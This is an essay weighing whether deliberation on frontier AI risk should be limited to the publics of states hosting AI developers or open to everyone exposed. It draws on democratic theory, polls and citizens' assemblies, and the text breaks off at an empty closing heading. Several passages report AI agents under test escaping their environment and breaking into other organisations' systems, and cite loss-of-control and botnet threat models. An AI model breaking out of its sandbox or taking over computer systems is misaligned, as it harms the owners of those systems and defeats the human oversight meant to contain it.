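# The case for confining AI risk deliberation to the publics of developer-hosting states

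## Which public should deliberate on frontier AI risk

In public deliberation on frontier AI risk, ordinary citizens meet to judge how much danger from the most capable AI systems they would accept, and on what terms companies may keep building them. Since 2025, campaigners, scholars and the head of at least one AI company have called for the public to have a say in the development of these systems. Most of them do not say which country's public they mean.

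The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known of these calls. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wrote and circulated it, and Fortune (2025) reported on it on 22 October. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including a former President of Ireland and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The full text, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how to measure buy-in or whose buy-in would count.

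*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the poll that the Future of Life Institute ran to accompany the Statement, a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever build it and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can make it safe and control it. Seventy-three per cent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said that no developer had been asking humanity whether this was OK, and that the Institute had. However, its respondents all lived in the US,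 which has about 4% of the world's population. The Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a second survey, of 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, in which 69% supported the prohibition.

Pollsters can ask more widely. In September 2026 the polling company Public First, working for Politico, put a milder question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country wanted a pause in the development of more powerful AI. That range is so narrow that the choice among these six countries would hardly have changed the answer to this question, but Public First did not poll in China.

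Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is just as unspecific about which public should have a say. In September 2026 he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", a line quoted by a critic in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. When Anderson Cooper of CBS News told him that nobody had voted for a change of this size, Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions, according to Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026). A vote of Americans or a vote of everyone would answer Cooper's complaint, but the two are very different. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Landemore raises this problem with 200 economists and AI researchers who had written that "we must act now", and she closes by asking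 who "we" is.

### What frontier AI risk is, and whom it reaches

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A host state is a state where a frontier developer has its headquarters or does its main research and training. The citizens of a host state are a host public, and those of any other state are an outside public. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the models these companies train. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

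A company's managers decide to train or release a model under the law of the state where they work, but the effects can reach other countries. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, so a flaw or a dangerous capability in a new model can reach people in most countries soon after release. Models can also break into computer systems. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach of an Australian government portal showed that systems in other countries are within reach too. In the summary of his essay in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warns that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could build persistent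 botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Whoever or whatever runs a botnet has no reason to leave out computers abroad. An engineered disease would also cross borders, as other diseases do.

Loss of control is the extreme case. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed in any country would threaten every nation and every citizen. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that lobbies for a ban, and many people doubt his premise that such systems are near or that nobody could control them. But anyone who accepts that premise must also accept that the danger would extend beyond the country where the system was developed.

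Outside publics can protect themselves against some risks on Amodei's list better than against others. A government with no frontier developer in its territory can still cushion job losses through taxes and labour law, and it can secure its own computer networks. But it can do very little by itself against an AI system that has escaped everybody's control. The complaint that outsiders bear risks they cannot limit is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which are also the subject of most calls for public consent.

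The confinement view holds that deliberation on frontier AI risk belongs with the host publics, chiefly those of the United States, China and the United Kingdom, because their governments can regulate the developers. The inclusion view holds that everyone exposed to the risk should take part. The dispute involves two principles of democratic theory, one that gives a say to everyone a decision affects and one that gives it to everyone a law or authority binds. Many outsiders share the objection of the European civic movement Eumans, which criticized in Eunews terms set "almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments".

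### How a mini-public works

Both sides usually have in mind a mini-public, a group of citizens who hear evidence and deliberate on a public question. Organisers usually choose the members by lot so that the group mirrors a population. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a mini-public as a combination of sortition, the random selection of citizens, with reasoned debate. A report from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the size of these groups at tens or hundreds of people. The host of the podcast Denizen likens the work to jury duty for policy recommendations. Her guest Claudia Chwalisz, who founded an organisation that promotes such bodies, adds that members cannot stand for re-election, so they don't have to raise campaign money or worry about the next vote.

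The organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send invitations to a large random sample of households. Most people decline. A second lottery among those who accept selects a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members hear and question specialists and interest groups, talk in small groups that each have a facilitator, and then draft recommendations and vote on them. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate used this process, starting with a long-term emissions target and producing concrete policy proposals. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, discusses Canada's assemblies on democratic expression, which recommended a new regulator for digital services, among other measures.

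In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing papers, and bring them together in moderated small groups that put questions to a panel of competing experts. The participants then answer the same survey again. They write no joint text, and the researchers report the spread of opinion after discussion and how far it has moved. In 2022, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on online deliberations about harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Small-group deliberation can therefore cross borders, though this subject was much less grave than human extinction. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the Lab's associate director, writes that small groups of insiders now settle the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors, and that the public should be included.

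A public dialogue is the British form of organised deliberation, in which citizens, scientists and officials discuss a technology before ministers make policy on it. Recruiters often select participants by quota rather than by lot. The scientists and officials attend much of the discussion, so citizens can press them and officials can hear the reasons behind a worry. Afterwards the facilitators write a report on participants' hopes, concerns and conditions for support. The report seldom contains a formal verdict.

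An opinion poll does none of this. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) writes that polls can offer only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's first survey read a short description of "superhuman AI" and some questions about benefits and risks, but they did not cross-examine anyone. The 64% figure is good evidence of unease among Americans, but we don't know whether several weekends of argument would raise or lower it.

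A Townhall columnist would keep the public out altogether, arguing that fear outweighs everything else when people vote on innovations, that few can imagine what does not yet exist, and that customers already steer AI through the market. This is an argument against a referendum more than against a mini-public, whose members get time and evidence and whose recommendations go to elected representatives. The columnist praises the American constitution for filtering public opinion through representatives in the same way. The appeal to the market also fails for people harmed by products they never bought.

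### Which questions to give it

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public define values and priorities, while experts handle technical implementation and matters the public cannot see, such as national security. Rose is a fellow at Georgetown University who previously worked on governance at Meta. He has Americans in mind throughout, and his examples include assemblies and panels on AI in Snohomish County and Utah, but the same division of labour would work for any public.

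The Hugging Face break-in raised some questions for specialists and others for citizens. Finding out how the agents left their test environment and what they touched takes specialists who can work in days, and it may turn up details that would help the next attacker. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to be typical of the public and meet over several weekends, is the wrong body for that work. But it can consider whether a company that has lost control of its agents may train stronger ones, and which safeguards the company should have in place first. The answers depend on how much danger people will accept and for what benefit, which engineering expertise can't settle. The assembly can also judge after an incident whether the company and its regulator acted as they had promised. It is too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but it can agree beforehand on what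 officials may and may not do when there is no time to consult.

The Statement on Superintelligence draws much the same line by making scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in separate conditions. In practice the two are harder to keep apart, since nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Other researchers think the danger is negligible. Two assemblies with identical values could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one heard only Hinton and the other only his critics.

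### Who deliberates, who testifies and who has to listen

It helps to distinguish three roles in a deliberation: the people who deliberate, the people who give them evidence, and the addressee, which is the authority the conclusions are meant to influence. The addressee need not govern the people who deliberate. In most citizens' assemblies, all three roles sit inside one country. Canadians, for example, hear mainly Canadian witnesses and send their recommendations to Ottawa. But the method doesn't require this. An American assembly could take testimony from Kenyans, and Meta's participants came from 32 countries while their addressee was a company in California.

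An organisation that has not committed to acting on the results of a public deliberation may ignore them. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide an AI model. The critic at Obsolete calls such exercises dressed-up "market research", because the company alone decides what to do with the answers, and because people are asked how they would adjust the technology but never whether to build it. Landemore views the experiment more favourably but also wants governments involved, since only public authorities can supply official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results. Even in a host state, it is unclear which authority people would choose. When the Future of Life Institute asked its American respondents who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came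 out just ahead of national government agencies.

Once these roles are separated, the confinement view can be read as three different claims. On the exclusive reading, only host publics should deliberate. On the priority reading, they should deliberate first, and others may follow as time and money allow. On the addressee reading, people anywhere may deliberate, as long as they direct their conclusions to host governments.

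Much of the appeal of the exclusive reading comes from the addressee reading. If only the US government can halt a training run in California, a recommendation to halt it should go to that government. But it does not follow that only Americans may write the recommendation. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a government heeds only its own citizens or that outsiders have no right to take part. Evidence could overturn the first premise, but the second is a moral claim that does not depend on how governments behave.

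The argument for the priority reading is that assemblies cost money, AI is moving fast, and a round in three countries is easier to finish than a round in two hundred. Its weak point is that the promised later round may never come, which would turn it into the exclusive reading in practice. A shortage of time also does not clearly favour host publics. Landemore starts from the same shortage and proposes a quick online consultation of people all over the world through the AI companies' own platforms, followed by slower national and global assemblies to correct it.

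A nurse in Nairobi might believe that only the American government can stop an American company, and for that very reason want an assembly of Kenyans, Indians and Americans to put its conclusions before Congress. She can accept the addressee reading and reject the exclusive one without contradiction. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) comes close to her position. It calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and stays independent of AI companies and national governments, and it names Washington and Beijing as the governments with the greatest capacity to shape the race. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) also calls for a global assembly, partly as a counterweight to the rivalry between the states that host the developers.

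## The case for deliberating where developers can be regulated

It takes several steps to get from "send the conclusions to Washington" to "let only Americans write them". In order, the argument for the confinement view runs:

1. People deliberate on frontier AI risk in order to change what happens, so their conclusions should reach someone who can act on them.
2. Only a few governments can bind frontier developers.
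3. Each of those governments answers to its own citizens.
4. Time is short, and so is money for deliberation.
5. The deliberation therefore belongs with the citizens of those few states.

Different people have defended the first four statements for different purposes, but none of them defends the fifth in its exclusive form. The argument is a reconstruction from their separate claims.

### Deliberation that reaches an authority

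Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) wrote *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit, when several groups were proposing a global citizens' assembly on AI. They grant that the idea sounds good but object that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level, so nobody would have to act on the results. Global institutions can publish principles but can't enforce them. Verhulst and Chwalisz also argue that global deliberation tends to produce advice too broad to implement, citing the one-sentence statements that an earlier global climate assembly issued.

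They would spend the money on assemblies for towns, regions and the European Union rather than on deliberation by host publics. These assemblies would take up questions such as which rules should govern AI in healthcare or what a university should let its students do with generative AI. They say that local people know local conditions and that trust grows where citizens can see a decision being influenced. They call this a complement to global governance, not a rejection of it. They single out only one large lawmaker, the EU, because it writes some of the most important new AI legislation, not because of where developers have their headquarters.

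A defender of confinement can still argue that deliberation should inform a body with the power to act on it, since a regional health authority can decide how its hospitals use AI but not whether a company in California trains a more dangerous model. But that power belongs to the body receiving the recommendations, wherever the participants live. A global assembly could report to the US Congress, which has ample power to act, though Verhulst and Chwalisz don't discuss that arrangement.

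*Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek 2006), the best-known survey of what mini-publics achieve, lists eight ways they can affect politics, including making policy outright, informing debate, testing whether the public will accept a proposal, and lending legitimacy to a decision. Mini-publics very rarely make policy themselves. They nearly always have to work through elected bodies, which keep the final say.

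Goodin and Dryzek's clearest case of uptake, which they call "hardwired", is the citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia. The provincial legislature created it by a unanimous vote, and the government promised beforehand that any change the 160 members recommended would go to a referendum. The members recommended a new voting system in December 2004. It narrowly failed in the referendum the next May, but nobody could ignore the recommendation.

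Eight Texas electric utilities were legally required to consult the public, and between 1996 and 1998 they did so by running deliberative polls among their customers. Support for energy conservation rose, and many participants were willing to pay more for renewable power. The companies began including these preferences in the plans they filed with the regulator. In 1999 the state legislature required retail sellers to get about 3% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2009. The polls were one of the causes, because they gave advocates of renewable energy evidence of public support that they had previously lacked.

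Both cases fit the confinement view, since the people who deliberated lived under the authority that acted. Two others in the survey fit it less well. In New South Wales, the state government paid for a citizens' jury on deposits for drink containers, but the premier had reportedly promised the beverage industry in advance that he would not legislate, whatever the jury said. It did not help the jurors that they were his own citizens and that the subject was within his power. In 1999, an Australian consensus conference, a small citizens' panel that questions experts in public, took up genetically modified food. Monsanto, an American company, sent a representative who treated the panelists as people who needed reassurance. Their hostile reaction chastened him, and the company changed its communications strategy. So a public outside the developer's home country did influence it, though the survey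 records no change to its products.

Goodin and Dryzek chose cases to show what is possible, and they say they have not tested why some mini-publics have an impact and others don't. Their examples suggest that a promise or legal duty in place beforehand matters a great deal. We can't tell from these examples whether Congress would treat the same recommendation differently if half the people who wrote it came from abroad.

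### Governments that can bind a developer

In June 2026, the US government showed how much a host government can do. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the more capable Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 for approved American users. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators complained that the Department of Commerce had relied on a rarely used authority and that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable",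 but they did not dispute that the order had worked.

Some of the people who build these models agree about where power lies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They are not asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

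The signatories chose to address Washington when they could have addressed their own managers or the United Nations. This is good evidence for the addressee reading of the confinement view, but no evidence for the exclusive reading. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of the signatories are presumably people in Britain petitioning a foreign government, and nobody seems to have thought their signatures out of place. The signatories are also employees with inside knowledge, not a cross-section of any public.

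The signatories' reasoning also complicates the claim about host governments. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their view that no company or country can slow things down alone. They therefore want Washington to back an international effort. If they are right, the American government is necessary for a slowdown but can't bring one about by itself, so a deliberation also has to secure the agreement of other governments, which have publics of their own.

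Some writers on diplomacy would accept that and still start with just the United States and China. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, on the eve of the two presidents' summit in Beijing, that their governments should begin with how to test models for extreme risks. He acknowledges that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own, since better security at biological laboratories, for example, would have to be worldwide. But he thinks the wider conversation needs them to "build the foundation for everyone else". MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar sequence, in which American and Chinese technical experts would exchange methods regularly and other countries might join over time. Any global forum that grew out of this would have no power to regulate.

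This applies the priority reading of the confinement view to officials, and it doesn't automatically extend to citizens. One reason to keep the official talks narrow is that each side has secrets. For example, Singer doesn't want either government to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and every extra delegation would make such secrets harder to protect. Members of a citizens' assembly have no such secrets, so including a Kenyan would add no security risk.

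Limiting talks to a few countries does not guarantee that they will be useful. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. But starting with many countries can leave out an important one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with members from a broad range of countries, but without China.

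### Whom those governments answer to

The confinement view depends on governments that are powerful and that listen to their own citizens more than to anyone else. This is plainly true in elections, where a senator from Ohio can lose her seat over something Ohioans want but not over something Kenyans want.

A mini-public of 150 Americans has only 150 votes, though, so a politician who has to choose between its considered view and the unconsidered view of everyone else has a clear incentive to go with everyone else. Goodin and Dryzek raise this problem themselves. The assembly's influence then depends on whether the wider public hears of its conclusions and agrees with them. This can happen, but the effect may not last. A week before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, participants in a televised deliberative poll swung heavily in favour, and opinion polls early the next week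 moved the same way. By the day of the vote the effect had worn off, and voters rejected the republic.

The claim is also weaker for China than for the United States, because Chinese citizens can't vote the national leadership out. Chinese officials may still care what the public thinks, and presumably care more about domestic opinion than foreign opinion. But this influence works through persuasion and reputation, which outsiders can also try to use.

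Another difficulty is that the British are a host public for DeepMind but an outside public for OpenAI. If only a government's own citizens belong in a deliberation addressed to it, the British have no more place than Kenyans in one addressed to Washington. Each host public would then have to deliberate separately, on the companies its own government can regulate. A joint deliberation among Americans, Britons and Chinese on the risk as a whole would already include outsiders, so limiting it to those three countries would need a further reason.

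Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that time may be too short. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A shortage of time favours holding few deliberations and holding them soon, whoever takes part. A mixed assembly would cost more than a national one because of travel and interpreters, but it might well cost less than three national ones. If governments did slow development, as Altman suggests may be necessary, there would be more time to include everyone else.

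### Law, coercion and the bounded demos

The argument so far is practical, and better evidence about how governments behave could overturn it. Political philosophers offer a defence that doesn't depend on whether governments act on the results of deliberation. It starts from the all-subjected principle, which holds that people bound by a law or authority should have a say in it, because a state owes a justification to those it forces to obey. The rival all-affected principle is broader. Fung and Gray (2024) sum up its appeal in *The All-Affected Principle* as the idea that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

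The difference between being affected by a law and being subject to it matters for frontier AI. If Congress required a licence for large training runs, the law would bind American companies and the people who run them, within a legal system to which all Americans are subject. A woman in Nairobi whose hospital lost its computer systems to an escaped model would be affected by the terms Congress set, but the law would not bind her, so she would have no claim to a say under the all-subjected principle.

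Two philosophers of global justice have made related arguments. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that the full demands of socioeconomic justice hold only among people under a common sovereign, who must obey its rules and also count as their joint authors. Michael Blake argued in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that because a state's coercion restricts its citizens' autonomy, the state must justify to them even how their shares of wealth compare, a justification it does not owe foreigners.

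Both were writing about the distribution of wealth, so applying their arguments to AI risk extends them. Both also accept that we owe something to people everywhere. Nagel holds that some minimal humanitarian duties apply across borders, and these must surely include not exposing foreigners to mass death. His view is therefore hard to use against the outsider's claim to safety, but easier to use against her claim to help decide how much safety is enough.

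Other theorists defend a bounded demos, or self-governing people. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the territorial state should set the limits because it secures the conditions of political equality, is the main place where people feel the solidarity that makes them take part, and establishes clear links between representatives and constituents. David Miller, in *Democracy's Domain* (2009), also stresses the trust and shared ethical ground that citizens need to deliberate well, which favours stable communities such as nations. However, Song thinks that defining the demos by coercion, as the all-subjected principle does, creates the same problems of size and stability as defining it by affected interests. A defender of confinement who cites both Song and the all-subjected principle is therefore relying on two theories that disagree.

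These theories are about who should rule, but a mini-public seldom has the power to rule. It meets for a few weekends, gives advice and disbands, so it has little need for a stable membership. Song's point about representatives and constituents is compatible with including foreign members, because if a mixed assembly advised Congress, American voters could still hold Congress responsible for how it used the advice. Solidarity is a better objection, since people who feel nothing for one another may deliberate badly. But that is a reason to design a mixed assembly carefully, and Meta's online discussions across 32 countries suggest that strangers can at least hold a conversation.

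Mark Warren makes the more general point, in his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that voting is only one way to have a say, alongside public argument, deliberation, protest, legal standing and representation by advocacy groups. Hardly anyone disputes that Kenyans shouldn't vote in American elections, but that doesn't show they shouldn't deliberate on American AI policy.

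The case also faces an older puzzle about where the boundary comes from. Abizadeh's *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that if a theory assumes a people and its boundaries existed before politics, it can't both justify power by that people's self-rule and determine who belongs to it. If Americans alone decided that only Americans should deliberate, their decision would presuppose the boundary it was supposed to justify. Song can partly avoid this problem because her reasons concern what states do well and don't require a people that existed before politics. But those reasons hold only for what states do well, and equality and solidarity among a state's own citizens won't protect outsiders from a risk that the state itself permits.

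The all-subjected principle may not even exclude foreigners. Robert Goodin, in another chapter of Fung and Gray's edited collection, points out that states often write laws for people who are neither their citizens nor on their territory. States have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens, and many now claim the same right over people who plan terrorism abroad. If being bound by a law gives a person a say in it, many foreigners should have a say, at least in those laws.

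According to MacCarthy and Schonander, some members of Congress want to legislate on who can use American technology in data centres in third countries. Such a law would in effect restrict whom an operator in another country may serve, and on Goodin's argument the operator would gain a claim to be heard. The June export order is a harder case, because it commanded Anthropic, while foreign users merely lost access to Fable. But Melissa Williams, in the same collection, recounts Abizadeh's argument that people kept out by a border are subject to the coercion that enforces it. Whether Fable's foreign users were also "subject" to American law depends on whether shutting someone out counts as coercing them.

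Even then, it is unclear what they would be entitled to. Williams distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the wide reading, people under a law have a right to help make it as equals. On the narrow reading, they have a right to contest it, so a foreign data-centre operator could challenge the rule but would have no place in the assembly that proposed it.

I doubt that any version of the principle suits catastrophic risk.

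A principle that gives a say only to people subject to a state's commands leaves out those harmed by an escaped model or an engineered disease, because nobody has commanded them to do anything. It also perversely gives more foreigners a claim to a say as American AI law reaches further abroad, but gives them none if Congress passes no AI law and leaves the danger in place.

### Facing a risk that one's own state permits

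A separate argument for host publics rests on responsibility, and it would hold even if no government listened. Companies train frontier models in California because American law allows it. If that endangers people around the world, Americans share some responsibility and have a duty to examine the danger and decide whether they can defend allowing it. They can't leave this to the companies or wait for a global assembly.

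Part of the case comes from Sean Gray's chapter in the Fung and Gray collection. Gray uses "usurpation" for the wrong of making a decision on someone's behalf while leaving them out of it. Even a benevolent technocrat who always gets the answer right commits this wrong, because she speaks and acts in your name without asking you. Gray thinks only full and equal inclusion can put it right. When the US government lets a company take risks with other people's lives, it acts in the name of Americans, most of whom have had no real part in the choice. Nagel's idea that citizens are joint authors of their state's rules likewise gives Americans a ground for deliberating that a Kenyan doesn't have, since Congress does not act in her name.

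The argument is a good reason to hold an American assembly soon, but a poor reason to hold only that one, because a duty to deliberate doesn't include a right to deliberate alone. Suppose a farmer's dam could flood the village below. He has a duty to inspect it and the villagers don't, but it would be strange for him to cite that duty as a reason to keep them away, especially as they know which houses stand lowest. Americans who want to know what they are imposing on other people have the same reason to hear from them.

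Responsibility also varies with power. An American or British voter has a little influence over what the government permits, and a Chinese citizen has less, so the duty is weaker in China, one of the three states that the confinement view names. Some responsibility also falls on people outside the host states, because hundreds of millions of them use these models and some of them help fund the next ones by paying for access.

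Gray extends the claim beyond the citizens of the state that acts. In one of his examples, the United States considers a law that would let heavy pollution flow into Canada. The law would not bind Canadians or be made in their name, but he thinks they would have a democratic complaint even if the Americans decided against it, because the United States would still have the power to pass it at any time.

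## The case for including everyone exposed to the risk

Gray's Canadians have a complaint against a law that would never bind them, and their complaint rests on the all-affected principle. Roman law had a maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle the form that most theorists now use, which is that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl thought anyone was unlikely to find a better general principle of inclusion, but began to doubt this one almost at once. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl wondered whether there was some wisdom in this.

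The friend's proposal would add billions of people to the American electorate and leave each American's vote worth very little. But people abroad whom American policy has harmed have good cause for complaint. Supporters of the inclusion view need a version of the principle that accounts for their complaint without giving them votes in American elections.

### Who is affected, and how much say they get

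On the narrowest version of the all-affected principle, only people whose lives a decision actually changes have a claim to take part in it. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this version is incoherent, because we can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is. Lagerspetz (2015) gives an example in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Suppose approving a project would change only Anna's situation and dropping it would change only Ben's. Anna is entitled to vote if the project goes ahead and Ben if it doesn't, so nobody knows who may vote until the vote is over. Most of us would say both should take part.

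Goodin therefore included everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. But a dollar spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". A middle version would include only people the decision will probably affect, but then someone has to estimate the odds.

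Theorists also disagree about how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that votes should be weighted in proportion to each person's stake. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one person and little to the other two. With equal votes, the two with little at stake can defeat every proposal, so that each person loses on the one question that matters to her. Weighting the votes lets each person win on that question. Goodin and Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total amount of voting power, to spread as they like over the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would adjust the weights according to how well off people are.

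Lagerspetz recalls that weighted voting in Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and that defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected the wealthy more. The same reasoning could favour the shareholders of an AI company, who may have billions of dollars at stake in a training run. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest does not depend on the amount of money involved, so a billionaire's investment could count for less than a poor community's way of life. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that people with more at stake have a stronger claim, but he thinks the public would see weighted votes as ranking citizens into classes. He would keep votes equal and let people with more at stake use other channels more, as parents do when they join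 a parent-teacher association.

### A private launch from Texas

Fung and Gray begin their book with the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas decides to deal with climate change by himself, using an enormous gun to fire sulfur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some regions get a milder climate or escape rising seas, while others get more frequent and severe storms. In the novel, Texas doesn't care and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Fung and Gray then ask whether the people who lose should have any say if the United States is well governed and Americans would gain on balance and fully support the launches.

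An American citizens' assembly could follow every rule of good deliberation and still approve the launches. Under the all-affected principle, its approval would not be enough, because everyone in the world should have a say. The world might still let the billionaire continue, since people whose homes would otherwise be flooded have a claim too, and many of them would presumably want him to. But they would have to make their case to the people facing the storms, and Americans would be one party among many. In the novel, foreign governments have no such forum, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

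A private company conducts a frontier training run under one country's law, but the danger crosses borders. If the run could produce a system that escapes human control, a Peruvian and a Californian both have a claim to a say in whether the run goes ahead, because both are exposed to the risk.

The comparison is imperfect, though, in a way that helps the confinement view. The launches create winners and losers, and in Fung and Gray's version the Americans win. A loss of control over AI would be as bad for Americans as for anyone else, so an American assembly that cared only about Americans would still have a strong reason to prevent it. Perhaps outsiders could rely on that self-interest to protect them too.

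However, how much risk it makes sense to accept depends on what you get in return. Most people outside the United States get only the use of frontier AI models, while Americans also get jobs, tax revenue and military advantages. Even if everyone faced the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, Americans could reasonably accept a risk that Peruvians could reasonably refuse. The shared danger therefore doesn't guarantee that host publics will choose as outsiders would, although we would need evidence to know whether they actually put their own priorities first.

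### Who "we" are

"We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement signed by economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI in a direction that benefits society. Landemore points out that the statement mentions society only there, as a beneficiary and not as a participant. She makes the same complaint about two recent forecasts. In *AI 2027*, which describes a race to superintelligence and a possible loss of control, the public is a population for elites to protect. In *Europe 2031*, which warns that Europe may become economically irrelevant, the public is at best an audience to rally behind a plan made in Brussels and in company boardrooms. She finds no proposal in either forecast for learning what ordinary people want from AI.

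Decisions meant to benefit people can harm them when they have little say. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation spent some $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose, and some critics say that the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors away from primary care. The people who suffered had had little opportunity to influence the foundation. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, who discuss the case in Fung and Gray's collection, think the foundation should have given them a say even if it had done no harm, because deciding for other people what is good for them fails to respect them as equals. The same could be said of a company that develops superintelligence for the good of humanity without consulting the people it means to benefit.

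Landemore argues against asking only the host publics, because the question of what AI is for "cannot be answered in Washington or Beijing alone". She expects different regions to give different answers. Western publics may emphasise privacy and precaution, while people in Africa and India may care more about economic development and control over their own data. If she is right, Americans can't work out what Indians want by imagining what they themselves would want.

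A defender of confinement might accept this argument about the purpose of AI and still want host publics to deal with the risks. But people can't say how much danger they would accept without considering what the technology is for. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily be more cautious, either. Someone who hopes AI will bring her village its first competent medical advice might accept more risk than an American who already has a doctor.

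Landemore concedes that her first step, a fast online consultation, might reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding them. Supporters of the priority reading could say the same about an assembly that began with Americans, Britons and Chinese. The precedent isn't very comforting for those left out, since women in many countries waited more than a century for the correction.

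### Everyone, about everything

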